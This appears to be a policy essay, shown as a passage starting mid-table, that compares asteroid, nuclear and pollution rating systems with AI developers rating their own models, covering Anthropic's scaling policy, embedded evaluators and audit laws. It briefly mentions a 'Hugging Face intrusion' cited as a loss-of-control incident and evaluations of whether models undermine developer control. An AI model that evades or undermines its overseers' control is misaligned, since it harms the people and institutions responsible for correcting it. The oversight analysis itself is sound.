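| AI capability thresholds | Developer of the model | Expensive safeguards, perhaps a delay | A few evaluators the developer has let in | Nobody outside the company |

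Since no outsider can overrule any of these raters, the differences between them come down to motive and data.

### Three asteroid centres

The three centres work separately from the same public observations of asteroids. For 2024 YR4, Borzych gives these estimates.

| Date | NASA | ESA | NEODyS | Torino levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | 0, 1 and 1 |
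| About 22 January 2025 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% | All 1 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | All 3 |

The December estimates differed by less than 20% but fell on opposite sides of a threshold, so the levels differed. In January ESA's estimate was almost double NASA's, yet the levels were the same. Comparing estimates is therefore a better way to tell whether two raters agree than comparing levels.

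Because the data were open, the centres could find out why they disagreed. According to Farnocchia, their specialists met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted each measurement, which ones they had rejected and how they handled timing errors. Their results moved closer together. If each centre had relied on private observations, an outsider could not have told whether NASA's lower figure came from different evidence, a different method or a wish to avoid a fuss.

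The centres also agreed at the second meeting that small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1% at the same time. ESA's estimate was already 0.99%, so ESA might have announced level 3 a few days earlier if it had acted alone. The centres gave up a little independence for a consistent message, which seems reasonable when the possible impact is almost eight years away. A similar agreement would be more worrying among raters with secret data, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the raters had agreed on when to announce a result or on what the result should be.

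Having several raters also protects against accidents. In January 2025, wildfires forced NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to close its buildings and shut down its servers, but the two European centres kept working. Japan's space agency ran its own calculations and got similar but slightly lower results.

Open data can lead to misleading coverage. An amateur used correct data to publish a map of where the asteroid might hit. A newspaper then redrew the map, wrongly adding several countries to the possible impact corridor, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had asked other organisations not to publish such maps yet. Specialists could easily spot the error, though, by comparing the newspaper's map with the original.

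### Countries that rate their own accidents

The national nuclear regulator usually assigns an event's INES rating. In the United States, NRC staff rate every event reported to them except those involving patient treatment. They normally propose a level within 48 hours of deciding that they can share the report, and the NRC reports any event at level 2 or above to the IAEA.

Events at level 0 or 1 go to the IAEA only if they have attracted international interest, and the NRC's commissioners first have three working days to review the rating. These are the cases in which people abroad are most likely to suspect that a rating is too low. The extra review could catch a rating that is too low, but it could also give officials a chance to defend it.

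A regulator has less to lose from a high rating than the plant's operator, but still works for a government that may own or promote the nuclear industry. The IAEA can advise a country on its rating but does not overrule it. Foreign regulators can only object in public, as France's did during the Fukushima accident.

The arrangement fails if no country admits that an event happened. In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent nuclear fuel. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) collected more than a thousand measurements, traced the material to the southern Urals, and thought the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia was the likely source. Russia denied any accident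 at Mayak.

The release was about 250 TBq of ruthenium-106. Under the INES manual, one terabecquerel of that isotope counts as 6 of iodine-131, so the release was equivalent to 1,500 TBq of iodine-131. That is in the level 5 range, as was the Windscale fire. The concentrations that reached the rest of Europe were too low to harm anyone, but that does not lower an INES rating. No country accepted responsibility, so the release never received an official rating.

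Other countries had good data in this case because their air filters had caught radioactive material from the release. They could estimate the size of the release and roughly where it came from, but they could not inspect the plant or issue a rating. INES has no second rater, whereas if one asteroid centre refused to publish a level, two others would still do so.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

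The best evidence on how a rater's incentives affect the result comes from factories in Gujarat, India. A scheme that began with a court order in 1996 required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, whom the regulator had to approve.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 as they were. The new system made four changes:

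- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers had the same kind of measurement repeated and found that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

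Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Accurate ratings led to these cuts, presumably because the regulator could punish violations and now knew about them.

The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. It also relied on a quantity that a second engineer could remeasure. Evaluators can repeat the measurements behind part of an AI rating, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, but no instrument directly measures how dangerous a model is.

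### Outside review at Anthropic

AI developers rate their own models and hold most of the evidence. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" under the 2026 policy, because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version of its risk reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review but rarely requires it. Version 3.4 requires a review when a report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research and leaves so much out of its public version that a reader couldn't judge the company's conclusions. The company's leadership or its trust decides whether the public version leaves out that much.

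The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand a review on its own initiative, and it has to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers are a real check, although the trust is part of the company's own governance.

Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies. They receive a nearly complete version of the risk report and have 30 days to comment. They must not reveal trade secrets but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

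Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and a reviewer can't change the rating. If the two executives justify going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's models with other companies' riskier ones, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

It can be hard to tell whether a review is compulsory. The rule refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, but in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold as a company, not with its newest model. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a review in that case.

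### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would do so too. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

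On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of the two best-documented arrangements differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
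| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and some sensitive information |
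| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, adds that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR can now publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

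At OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish something an employee said unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. That seems right, because readers can allow for a gap in the evidence only if they know about it.

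In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

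Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, where they see far more than an outsider could. METR has something like this access, but it lacks the inspectors' power. A bank doesn't choose its inspectors, and they work for an authority that can order it to change.

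Some of the evaluators also have business ties to the companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is doing work meant primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

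Even an evaluator with its own funding can lose access to the company it evaluates. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do another evaluation. In Gujarat, the researchers removed the plants' power to choose their auditors as well as their power to pay them, whereas independent funding alone removes only the power to pay.

### Laws and the White House accord

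On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company could choose a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking the law. It may still have had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its new assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

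States have gone further. Illinois has opted to legally require AI developers to undergo audits, and California has opted for a registry of AI auditors. Both are useful, since developers can't skip a compulsory audit and a registry makes it easier to identify qualified auditors.

But Gujarat's auditors were missing most of the violations even though audits were already compulsory and the auditors were approved. Laws of this kind will probably work much better if they also stop developers from choosing their auditors, or at least let someone repeat part of the audit.

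Courts can also get evidence for a rating, and unlike an invited evaluator, they can order a company to hand over records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Lawsuits are a slow way to get a rating, though, and usually start after something has gone wrong.

### Self-rating or independence

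The strongest argument for letting developers rate their own models is that they have the training data, the failed experiments and the staff who know where to look. They can also show their own experts material that would help criminals if it leaked.

Developers can also rate their own models faster than outside assessors can. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a little over two months after Mythos 5.1, so an outside rating could describe a model that customers no longer use. Outside expertise is scarce too. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two apparently separate outside opinions may come from the same small organisation.

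These arguments support involving the developer in a rating, but they don't show that it should make the final decision. Giving evaluators employee-level access answers much of the first objection. Evaluators can also reduce the delay by starting during training, as METR is doing with OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. A company could still release a model under its own provisional rating, much as countries provisionally rate their own nuclear events, provided that an outsider could later correct the rating.

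So far there is little evidence that self-ratings of AI models are badly biased. In its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. That is reassuring, but Anthropic chose METR and supplied much of its information.

A version of the Gujarat experiment would be a better test. An independent fund could pay evaluators and assign them to models at random. The evaluators would have the same access as the developer's own testers and would submit their ratings before seeing the developer's. If the outside ratings were higher about as often as they were lower, developers would have a good case for continuing to rate themselves. If the outside ratings were usually higher, or if developers' own results repeatedly fell just below a threshold, that would suggest the same problem as in Gujarat.

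Researchers could also check which ratings were accurate by seeing, after each serious incident, whether the developer or the outside evaluators had identified the weakness beforehand. This would take a long time, because the leading companies release perhaps a few dozen major models a year, while Duflo and her colleagues studied 473 factories.
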